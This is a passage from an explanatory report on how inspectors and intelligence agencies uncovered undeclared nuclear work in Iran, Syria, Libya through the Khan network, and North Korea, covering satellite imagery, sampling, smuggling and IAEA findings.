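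In March 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to the 180-day rule. If it was entitled to do that, it told the IAEA about Fordow on time. The IAEA replied that a state cannot drop an agreed rule on its own. Iran said it had turned the site into an enrichment project in the second half of 2007, so even by its own account it was about two years late under the rule it had tried to drop.

The White House also argued that construction had begun before March 2007, while Iran still accepted the stricter rule, so Iran had broken its obligations under any interpretation. This is harder to prove. Commercial satellite images showed the IAEA that building work took place at the site from 2002 to 2004 and resumed in 2006. But Iran said the tunnels were originally one of several emergency shelters for government organizations, and images of tunneling cannot show whether that is true.

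Brannan (2009), in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, estimated that work on the enrichment plant began between January 2006 and June 2007, a period that includes the disputed month. Governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006, and the agency asked Iran for the original drawings and access to the designers. The IAEA's argument is stronger because it does not depend on when construction began.

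### The stolen archive and the warehouse

In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large collection of papers about Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a storage building in Tehran, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control. Israel announced the theft that spring and shared documents with the IAEA. On 27 September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly about a second building, a warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran, and urged inspectors to go there. Iran said the warehouse was a carpet-cleaning business.

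In *Revealed*, Albright, Heinonen and colleagues compared commercial satellite images and found that Iran had begun emptying the warehouse after Israel revealed the archive. The archive's theft had apparently alarmed the people guarding the warehouse, which was a separate secret. The Institute for Science and International Security later found signs that Iran had spread earth and rubble where shipping containers had stood.

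Inspectors visited the building in February 2019, five months after Netanyahu's speech, and Reuters reported that their samples contained traces of processed uranium. Davenport, an arms control analyst, saw no sign that Iran had used the building for ongoing secret nuclear work, and storage would explain the traces equally well.

The delay still limited what inspectors could learn. FDD (2019), from a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, pointed out that a sample shows only what was at the exact spot it came from. By February the containers were gone, so laboratories could establish that uranium had been at the warehouse, but not how much or what else had been removed with it.

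From 2019 the IAEA also investigated sites at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) reported that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency judged that these three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s.

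That judgment came more than twenty years after the agency had reported no evidence of a weapons program. The archive helped because papers can record what scientists were trying to do, which particles rarely reveal. But papers can be forged, and the stolen ones described work that was at least fifteen years old. Samples gave investigators physical evidence they could use without having to trust Israel.

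### Did Iran have a point about forgery and spying?

Iran has rejected this kind of evidence for years. In 2009 it called an earlier set of documents about weapons research "false and fabricated". In official comments carried by the state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran said it had no undeclared locations and that the IAEA had no authentic evidence of any. A joint government statement, reproduced in IRNA's *Tehran* (2025), said Israeli fabrications had shaped the May 2025 report.

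Forged papers cannot explain the uranium particles at Turquzabad, or the commercial photographs of the site being cleared. Someone would have had to plant the uranium, and Iran's account of the warehouse did not satisfy the IAEA. Still, it was reasonable to worry about forgery. The IAEA itself had exposed the Niger documents as fakes in 2003, and Israel has strong reasons to want Iran condemned. Iran also had a fair complaint about procedure, since it had not seen all the papers it was supposed to rebut. In 2009 the IAEA said it would help if the governments that supplied the papers allowed more to be shared with Iran.

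Iran has also accused inspectors of spying. The blog emptywheel quotes an Iranian official who suggested that an inspection visit was connected to an explosion that cut off a plant's power. Nobody has shown that inspectors were involved. The fear of spying has a better basis, because American intelligence used UNSCOM's work in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping in the 1990s.

Intelligence agencies clearly pass information to inspectors. Colin Powell said publicly that the IAEA was making discoveries in Iran thanks to "information that intelligence made available", according to Bellona, an environmental group. The IAEA's best defense is that it checks such tips itself, as it did when it compared the Fordow designs with the actual building. Iran had also obtained a confidential IAEA safeguards document, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's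 Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). A state that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare its answers or remove evidence before they arrive.

### After the inspectors lost access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and included more strikes on nuclear sites.

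Inspectors have not returned to the bombed facilities since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November 2026, their only recent inspections had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November in which the IAEA told its members that it still did not know the Isfahan plant's "exact location", its status or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats had said they believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was targeted in 2025. So although Iran has formally declared the plant, inspectors know less about it than they knew about Fordow a month after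 Iran's letter in 2009.

The missing uranium is probably the greater danger. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That stockpile contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where it is.

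Enriching 60% uranium further would take a much smaller plant than starting from natural uranium. On the National Research Council's assumptions, making a significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units. Starting from 60% uranium and leaving waste at 20% takes only about 60 units. Roughly 150 centrifuges, each providing 5 units a year, could do that in a month, although Iran's oldest model would need several times as long. A hall for 150 machines would be far smaller than Fordow, which Western agencies needed about three years to be confident about.

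Satellites can still watch tunnel entrances and new construction, and spies may know more than governments have made public, but neither can replace a physical count of the uranium. While inspectors had access, they used seals, cameras and regular measurements to keep an unbroken record of the uranium stock, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. That record has been broken for almost a year and a half. Even if Iran readmits inspectors, a shortfall would not prove that Iran had diverted uranium, because some of it may be under rubble or have escaped from damaged cylinders.

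The IAEA reported in November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This finding reflects missing evidence and does not show that Iran is building a bomb. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed that inspectors return in stages. Iran may be hiding uranium, or it may be withholding locations for fear they will be bombed. Outsiders cannot easily tell which without inspections. In Iraq, a similar gap after 1998 left analysts relying on old suspicions and unreliable informants.

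## How did Syria build a reactor almost unnoticed?

Early on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor beside the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Syria had begun building it in about 2001 with North Korean help. The country belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards, but no government had told the IAEA about the reactor. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, called the building an unused military site. American officials called the site Al Kibar, after the nearest town, while the IAEA calls it Dair Alzour, after the province.

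### A reactor inside a plain box

Much of what the public knows about the building comes from the transcript of the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), held seven months after the strike. The reactor was cooled by gas and used graphite to slow its neutrons, like the one at Yongbyon where North Korea makes plutonium. The two also had similar patterns of openings for fuel and control rods. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) estimates that the Syrian reactor had 843 fuel channels and a heat output of 25 megawatts or more. That is enough to make about one significant quantity of plutonium a year.

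The main hall at first had a recognizable outline, much like Yongbyon's. Syrian builders then enclosed it in thin walls and a light roof, so that it looked like a plain box. They had built a large part of it below ground, in a canyon and behind a bank of earth.

Pipes carried the reactor's cooling water from the Euphrates up the canyon to an underground tank, and another pipe returned the warm water to the river. Syria therefore did not need a cooling tower like the one whose steam had revealed Yongbyon's start-up in 1986. It also buried the high-voltage equipment that supplied the site. No power lines led out of the building, which helped hide it but also made it hard to explain as a power station.

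Missing defenses are weak evidence that a site is harmless. The Associated Press (2008) reported that Assad asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site "not guarded by anti-aircraft guns", but Iraq had left Tarmiya undefended too.

### How suspicion became certainty

Commercial satellites photographed the site between 2001 and 2007, and the IAEA later used their images to measure the building. But American analysts did not notice it until 2005 or 2006. When they searched their archive, the only high-quality imagery showed a building that was already complete on the outside. They could see no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system. The reactor had never run, so it gave off no heat or krypton-85. Syria did not finish the pump house and pipeline until early August 2007.

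The movement of people led analysts to the site. In 2001 US agencies obtained information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. With it they reinterpreted older reports and concluded that the cooperation had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 they thought, based on who was involved, that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know where the work was. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dair Alzour region, searched satellite images of the region and found the building.

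In the spring of 2007 they acquired dozens of photographs taken with handheld cameras inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. Press accounts have generally credited Israeli intelligence with obtaining them, but the officials at the briefing refused to identify the source. One picture showed the reactor's steel liner before workers installed it, and another showed the vertical tubes in the top of the reactor before workers poured concrete around them.

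The photographs could have been fakes, or pictures of Yongbyon, so analysts compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in overhead images. In one case they traced a ventilation duct from the reactor hall to a window, then found the same duct coming out of that window in a satellite picture. By then Syria had been building for about six years, and the officials thought the reactor was within weeks or months of starting up.

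The agencies gave President Bush four conclusions and graded the evidence for each.

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched overhead images |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of contacts |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, rising after the strike | The design, visits by North Korean specialists and a cargo shipment in 2006 |
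| The reactor was meant for a weapons program | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of the rest of a weapons program |

The officials believed all four conclusions. They gave the last one "low" confidence because it depended more on reasoning than on evidence. The reactor could not supply electricity and was poorly suited to research, so they saw no use for it except making plutonium for weapons. They had also considered whether North Korea wanted the plutonium for itself and decided that it had probably helped Syria for cash.

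Reporters at the briefing pointed out gaps in the officials' case. Syria would need uranium fuel for the reactor, as well as a reprocessing plant, but the officials could not say where the uranium would come from and knew of no reprocessing plant in the area. One official agreed that the project "makes no sense without that". One reporter noted that the design was an old British one, long available, so Syria might have copied it without help. The officials replied by citing evidence of contacts between North Korea and Syria, including a photograph of the head of North Korea's reactor fuel plant with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission.

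The agencies handled their uncertainty better than they had over Iraq in 2002. One official said they separated evidence from assessment more strictly because of lessons from "previous experience". Politicians paid less attention to the distinction. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, which sounds much firmer than the agencies' "low confidence".

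### Seven weeks of clearing up

After the strike, Syrian crews covered the ruins with tarpaulins, worked at night and cut openings to remove equipment. On 10 October they blew up what remained, and by the end of the month they had buried the site under earth.

The demolition also helped the Americans by stripping away the light outer structure and leaving heavy concrete standing, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers. Their positions matched those in a computer model based on the photographs. Syria later put up a new building on the site and connected the river pumps to a civilian water-treatment plant about 5 kilometers away.

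Outsiders still had little evidence. The blog Arms Control Wonk had nicknamed the building the "Box on the Euphrates", and its post *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) responded to news of the photographs with "Well, finally, some evidence." The United States briefed Congress, reporters and the IAEA on the same day, 24 April 2008.

### The IAEA's single visit

Inspectors reached Al Kibar in June 2008, more than nine months after the strike. Syria let them take samples but did not give them the building's plans or show them the debris. It also kept them away from three other places that governments had linked to the reactor, arguing that these were military sites and that it owed the IAEA nothing more. The agency replied that safeguards agreements make no exception for military sites, but Syria did not let inspectors back in. The IAEA never used its power to demand a special inspection.

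The samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and how they were spread over the site. Uranium in munitions is also normally depleted, meaning it contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The other traces were weaker evidence, because the graphite particles were too small for a purity test and the types of stainless steel also had non-nuclear uses.

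The inspectors made more progress by checking Syria's statements against the site. Syria said the building was for missiles, but its openings and hatches did not suit missiles, and a missile building would not need so much water. Syria said the river pumps served the water-treatment plant, but satellite images showed that no pipe connected them before the strike. Syria also said the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but the inspectors saw the buried power equipment and watched all the pumps running.

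Another clue was that Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The commission stopped the remaining deliveries after the building was destroyed.

Syria did cooperate over a small research reactor it had declared, where inspectors had found other unexplained uranium particles. It changed its story and admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound. Samples from the plant that had supplied the raw uranium were consistent with this account, and the IAEA treated the matter as routine.

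In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It noted that absolute proof is impossible in such cases and that it must draw reasonable inferences. Syria was subject to the stricter reporting rule of the 1990s, so building in secret was itself a breach. On 9 June the IAEA's board referred Syria to the UN Security Council, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, but the Council took no action.

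### What inspectors found in 2024–2026

Shortly before it fell, Assad's government allowed inspectors to sample three related locations. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, reported in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2025) that one location had many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, says a 2024 visit was to Al Kibar itself, but in September 2025 Grossi was still planning to go there.

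Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised full access. On 17 July 2026 it told the IAEA about nuclear material at a site Syria had never declared. Inspectors went there in August and confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), 55 tonnes of it were in fuel rods, and Syria had made the reactor's fuel at a plant on its own territory.

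Excavators at Al Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that the IAEA linked one of the other locations to making fuel and another to "planned reprocessing activities". Reporters had noticed these two gaps in 2008. The new findings make it considerably more likely that the reactor was meant for weapons, although no public evidence shows that Syria was designing a bomb.

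The IAEA confirmed the reactor about 25 years after construction began, and almost 19 years after Israel destroyed it. The board closed the inquiry unanimously on 9 September 2026, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Britain supported the decision but still wanted to know where the uranium had come from, its representative said in *Syria* (Farrey, 2026). Grossi said he had no current mandate to investigate North Korea's role, as reported in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026).

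### Should governments have told the IAEA sooner?

The United States obtained the photographs about a year before it shared its evidence with the IAEA. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency in 2008, deplored the delay and said that Israel's use of force undermined "the due process of verification", in a statement quoted in Ynet's *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor*.

The official explanation covers only the second part of that year. American officials said they had kept quiet after the strike because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate against Israel and start a wider war. They disclosed the evidence once they thought this danger had passed, hoping this would also help them negotiate with North Korea and press Iran. At the briefing they gave no reason for leaving the IAEA out before the strike. They said only that they had considered combining diplomacy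 with threats of force, and that Israel had decided on its own to attack.

The case for secrecy before the strike was reasonable. Any question from the IAEA would have warned Syria that others knew about the reactor. Syria could then have brought in air defenses or rushed to start the reactor, and bombing it while it was running could have spread radioactive material. Inspectors also could not have forced their way in. Syria had no Additional Protocol, and Iran had already shown at the Kalaye Electric workshop how much a state can alter while it delays a visit.

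But a reactor is much harder to clear away than a workshop. Syria could have removed equipment from Al Kibar, but it could hardly have removed the concrete vessel without demolition work visible to satellites. Inspectors who got inside in mid-2007 could probably have identified the reactor in one visit. If Syria had refused them entry, that would have been informative too, because the building was still standing and detailed photographs justified the request. Confirmation by the IAEA would also have persuaded governments that no longer trusted American intelligence after Iraq.

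Keeping the IAEA out was defensible if the overriding aim was to ensure the reactor never ran, but it was a poor way to establish what Syria had done. Whether to involve the IAEA was a harder choice after the strike, because the risk of retaliation was probably greatest in the same few weeks when inspectors could still have examined the ruins.

As with the reactor, the United States and Israel seem to have delayed telling the IAEA about the uranium store. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they discussed "Site 99", apparently the site Syria declared in July 2026, for more than a year before Washington involved the agency. Israel had bombed the entrances after Assad's fall and threatened to bomb the site again. Syrian officials reportedly told the Americans they had not known it held nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the foreign minister as saying that Syria "acted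 on its own initiative" in reporting it. A US official told Axios that the material included yellowcake. This time the inspectors arrived while the evidence was still there, and they found finished reactor fuel.

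## How did trade and shipping expose the Khan network and Libya?

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. It had been under IAEA safeguards since 1980 and had been trying to enrich uranium in secret for almost as long. Libya had bought nearly all of its nuclear technology abroad, much of it from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose centrifuges also went to Iran. American and British spies got inside this network, and in October 2003 their governments used this intelligence to stop the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

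### From buying to selling

In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company that helped build an enrichment plant for Urenco, a European consortium. According to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), his employers asked him to translate documents on advanced German centrifuges into Dutch and left him alone with the documents for 16 days. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and by August 1975 Pakistan was buying centrifuge components from Urenco's own suppliers. Khan took Dutch and German designs to Pakistan and built the plant that enriched the uranium for the country's first nuclear test, in 1998.

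Khan equipped that plant by recruiting European engineers and dealers who could buy what Pakistan could not openly order. He later used the same people to sell centrifuge technology. openDemocracy dates his first major deal to 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room. Iran struggled to build centrifuges from the designs and returned in 1993 for machines and parts. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, told Malaysian police that he had shipped Iran two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases, according to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). North Korea is believed to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) from RUSI, a London defense institute.

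Libya placed the largest order. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya decided that the work was beyond its abilities. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two more advanced centrifuges, then ordered 5,000 of them and later raised the order to 10,000. A working plant of that size could make about ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year, based on the US National Research Council's assumptions.

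RUSI estimated that such a plant needed about a million parts. Khan's network spread the work over companies in 13 countries. According to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, American and British investigators later identified about half a dozen key workshops, which the network had picked for the parts they could make.

### Why the parts looked harmless

The best-known workshop was SCOPE, an engineering company near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 employees, which made parts for cars and the oil and gas industry. Tahir gave it a single order worth about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million. The staff thought they were making oil and gas equipment for a customer in Dubai. They used 300 tonnes of aluminum in grades that export controls did not cover. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent 14 kinds of component to a Dubai trading company in four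 shipments.

Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had placed at the factory as a consultant, took back the drawings after each job and erased them from the computers. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him.

When Malaysian nuclear officials saw photographs of the seized parts, they said the pieces could fit "many industrial or home components". Malaysia had an interest in clearing SCOPE, a Malaysian company, but the pieces were hard to identify as centrifuge parts. The rotor is the most distinctive part of a centrifuge, and SCOPE made only stationary parts, such as casings and flanges.

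The quantities were more revealing. The police list of the seized cargo includes 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which suggests matching sets for 2,208 machines, more than a fifth of Libya's order. An official would have needed the whole list and some knowledge of centrifuges to notice this. Malaysian customs officers would have seen only aluminum parts going to Dubai, and the ship's papers described the cargo for Libya as "used machine parts".

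The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* explains that the network also chose to send controlled goods through places with weak export laws, such as Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa. It used false papers to hide who would use the goods, then quietly shipped them on. The Malaysian police said some European suppliers probably guessed what the parts were for, while others had no idea.

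### How spies got inside

During the 1990s British intelligence picked up occasional clues that Khan was discussing sales. By April 2000 it had linked him to enrichment equipment for a customer it thought was Libya, and by March 2002 it knew he had production facilities in Malaysia. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, quotes George Tenet, the agency's director at the time, as saying that spies had penetrated the network "through a series of daring operations over several years".

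Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich were among the CIA's informants. Friedrich had supplied Khan since the 1970s. When the family began helping the CIA is disputed. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Friedrich told a Swiss court in 2012 that he had made the first contact himself. The family's $1 million contract with a CIA front company was dated 18 June 2003, but press reports say Urs was recruited in 2000 or 2001. According to Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N supplies, says NYT*, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA paid the family $10 million over four years, some of it in a suitcase. If the Tinners started only in 2003, the agencies must have had other sources, because by then they had known about Malaysia for more than a year.

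Urs left SCOPE in October 2003, taking his personnel file and his computer's hard disk. The Malaysian police thought he was trying to hide his involvement. According to Arms Control Wonk (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind wrote that the CIA had timed Urs's departure to match the seizure of the ship.

The Tinners were useful to the CIA but not entirely open with it. They apparently never told it that they held designs for nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008). The Swiss judges thought the family had cooperated mainly for money and to escape punishment, and the Tinners would not explain in court what their help had achieved. Outsiders can't easily check what it achieved, because the Swiss government, under American pressure, secretly destroyed about 900,000 files of evidence.

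### The seizure at Taranto

In late September 2003 the agencies learned that the BBC China, a German-owned freighter, was taking thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* (2003). Stopping the ship would warn Khan, so the Americans first went to Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. On 25 September CIA director George Tenet showed Musharraf blueprints that the CIA had stolen from Khan.

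With German and Italian consent, the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy in early October. By one account, officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The officials could identify the containers only because of earlier intelligence. Without it, customs inspectors would probably not have picked these containers, or recognized the parts if they had opened them.

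The seizure missed one container of centrifuge parts on the ship. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records that the container reached Libya in March 2004, after Libya had renounced the program, and that Libya reported the delivery itself. Tahir also claimed that a Turkish supplier's goods on the same ship got through, and that he sent electrical equipment to Libya two weeks after the seizure.

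The Bush administration credited the seizure to its Proliferation Security Initiative, a new coalition of governments willing to stop illicit cargoes. Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with the seizure. Tobey thinks that the ship would almost certainly have been stopped without it, but that German and Italian membership made stopping the ship easier.

### Did the seizure make Libya disarm?

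By the end of December, American officials were telling reporters that the interception had helped push Libya to give up its weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Libya called the evidence from the ship "a critical factor" in the country's decision to open its programs.

But Libya had begun talking well before the ship sailed. In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, its intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, and Saif al-Islam Qadhafi, a son of its ruler, told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about weapons. They used a channel set up to deal with the Lockerbie airliner bombing. Muammar Qadhafi had been trying since the late 1990s to end Libya's isolation and attract foreign investment. American analysts had already suggested that he might give up his weapons as a next step. The WMD Commission adds that slow progress on the bomb may have made giving them up easier.

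But six months of talks produced little. The Libyans asked for concessions and resisted inspections, though in September Qadhafi said he might accept "visits" by experts. On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure and showed them evidence of their enrichment program. They replied that people who didn't know about the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. That is possible, since Libya had placed the order years earlier. The first American and British experts arrived on 19 October.

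The Libyans still concealed much of the nuclear work from this team. They did not admit to a weapons program, or to having nuclear weapon design materials from Khan, until December, after the negotiators had confronted them with more intelligence. This timing suggests that Libya started talking because it wanted better relations, but that it most likely stopped concealing the work because of the seizure and the intelligence behind it. It is impossible to know whether Libya would eventually have disarmed without the seizure.

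### What inspectors found, and what they missed

The disclosures allowed the WMD Commission to compare American estimates with what Libya actually had. The table gives the Commission's findings and one later discovery reported by Tobey.

| Program | US estimate before the disclosure | What turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | A weapon possible as early as 2007 | Uranium and many centrifuge parts, but no operating enrichment plant |
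| Chemical agent | At most about 100 tonnes of mustard agent | About 24 tonnes |
| Chemical bombs | About 1,000 | More than 3,500 unfilled munitions, then several hundred filled ones in 2011 |
| Biological | Probably at least small-scale research | No evidence of an active program |

The agencies correctly identified what Libya was buying but overestimated how quickly it could use it. The commission found that analysts had often equated buying equipment with being able to make a weapon, the same error it had found in the assessments of Iraq. Libya had completed its first successful test of a single centrifuge only by October 2000. Inspectors found parts for the advanced model still in unopened boxes, and no rotors for the 10,000 machines on order. Libya had about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, a tenth of what it had originally arranged to buy, and said it had never enriched any.

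Libya also handed over documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, which it had received from Khan's network in late 2001 or early 2002. Libya said it had never studied them, even to check whether they were genuine. This surprised the IAEA, given how much effort Libya had put into enrichment, but inspectors found no sign of weapon design work. The agency also admitted that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove Libya's claim that it had never received other copies.

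Libya's first account of its nuclear history ran to four pages and left out its early dealings with Khan. The IAEA learned about them in 2007 from members of the network. A former employee of another middleman revealed that Libya had sought designs for other nuclear plants. These included a small reprocessing plant that could have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Libya was cooperating by then, but inspectors still needed foreign suppliers to fill gaps in its account.

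Some equipment never reached Libya. After the seizure, South African police raided a workshop near Johannesburg and found a system built to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Libya also reported that some centrifuge parts it had ordered never arrived. The missing parts made American and British officials suspect an unknown fourth customer, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2005), although suppliers could instead have cheated Libya.

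Libya's secret enrichment work began in the early 1980s, so intelligence agencies took nearly two decades to identify the program, and inspectors took more than two decades to confirm it. The IAEA missed it throughout, even though Libya had asked the agency in 1982 for technical help with producing uranium fluorides, the family of compounds used in enrichment.

### Watching or acting

Khan could have been stopped much earlier. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him, because they wanted to monitor him. Arresting him might only have delayed Pakistan's centrifuge program, since other countries have developed centrifuges without foreign help. But it might have kept him from supplying Iran, North Korea and Libya.

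In 2000, once the agencies understood what Khan was selling, they again had to choose between acting immediately and waiting. Tenet later argued that acting on the first evidence would have removed only part of the network and let the rest "regenerate and grow again". Waiting allowed the agencies to identify suppliers, bank accounts and customers. It also gave them evidence strong enough to confront Musharraf, who was reluctant to act against a national hero.

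Tobey writes that the CIA tried to limit the danger by watching Khan very closely. Yet Libya received uranium hexafluoride in September 2000 and February 2001, the weapon documents about a year later, and large deliveries of centrifuge parts from December 2002. Before any of this arrived, British intelligence already suspected that Khan was supplying Libya.

Waiting turned out well in Libya, mainly because Qadhafi then let the Americans remove the equipment. Nobody could recover the designs in the same way. In 2008 the IAEA warned that much of the network's information, including material on weapon design, was electronic and easy to spread. Waiting therefore makes more sense when a network sells machines, which governments can later seize, than when it sells information.

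Closing the network did not lead to many convictions either. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, received a pardon and spent several years under house arrest. Albright and Rietz count at least 50 key participants, and courts never punished most of them.

### Searching the trade records

Spies found the people in Khan's network before they found the shipments. Researchers have since tried the reverse, starting with shipments to find smugglers. C4ADS, a Washington research group, used millions of trade records to map nuclear supply chains in South Asia, according to NTI's *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data*. C4ADS then ran a two-year pilot with NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, to see how much of this work software could do.

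The project described in NTI's *Signals in the Noise* used public records that name the companies involved in each transaction. The paper reports that automating the preparation of these records saved analysts hundreds of hours and helped find twice as many potentially high-risk companies as earlier manual work. In a test on more than four million records, machine-learning models produced 50 new leads, few enough for people to check by hand. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the entities the project had identified to an export control list.

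Those listings suggest that the method finds companies that matter to governments, although a listing doesn't prove that a company smuggled anything. NTI acknowledges that public data are uneven and that trade patterns differ between regions. Its hope that evading detection may one day be impossible seems too optimistic. In trade records, SCOPE would have looked like an ordinary engineering company selling aluminum parts to a trader in Dubai. An analyst would have needed a reason to look closer, such as the involvement of Tahir, who had sold air conditioners to Khan's laboratory in the 1980s.

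## Can inspectors tell whether a declaration is complete? North Korea and South Africa

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA could no longer assume that a state's first declaration was complete. It soon had to check declarations from two countries at once. South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991 and North Korea's in April 1992. Both countries had made material for nuclear weapons before inspectors arrived, and both at first said that inspectors could visit any site they liked. In both cases, the inspectors' first calculations did not match the declaration. South Africa helped the inspectors find out why, but North Korea did not.

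### Ninety grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, after American intelligence spotted a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometers north of the capital. It brought its safeguards agreement into force nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997). The reactor had been running since 1986, and by the time the agreement took effect, newspapers had reported a suspected reprocessing plant nearby.

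In May 1992 North Korea declared both plants. It called the reprocessing plant, a building six stories high and 180 meters long, the Radiochemical Laboratory. Officials said the plant had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods, and had recovered about 90 grams (about 1% of a significant quantity).

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled the purified plutonium. North Korea agreed to this, although it didn't have to. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with former IAEA officials recorded by PNNL, a US national laboratory, one participant explains why: "They didn't know how powerful it was." The IAEA itself had only just begun using the technique, in Iraq.

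Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes how the results contradicted the declaration. Laboratories dated the plutonium by the americium-241 that had built up in it since reprocessing. If a sample contains an amount x of americium-241 and an amount y of plutonium-241, then:

time since separation = (1/λ) × ln((x + y) / y)

Here λ is the decay rate, about 0.05 a year. After one year about 5% of the original plutonium-241 has become americium, after two years 9%, and after three years 14%. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only in 1990, all the samples should have dated to that year. Instead, they indicated separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

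The inconsistency might have had an innocent explanation. Workers had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other and distorted the dates. But inspectors had also wiped nearby surfaces where nobody used solvents, and those samples showed the same kind of inconsistency.

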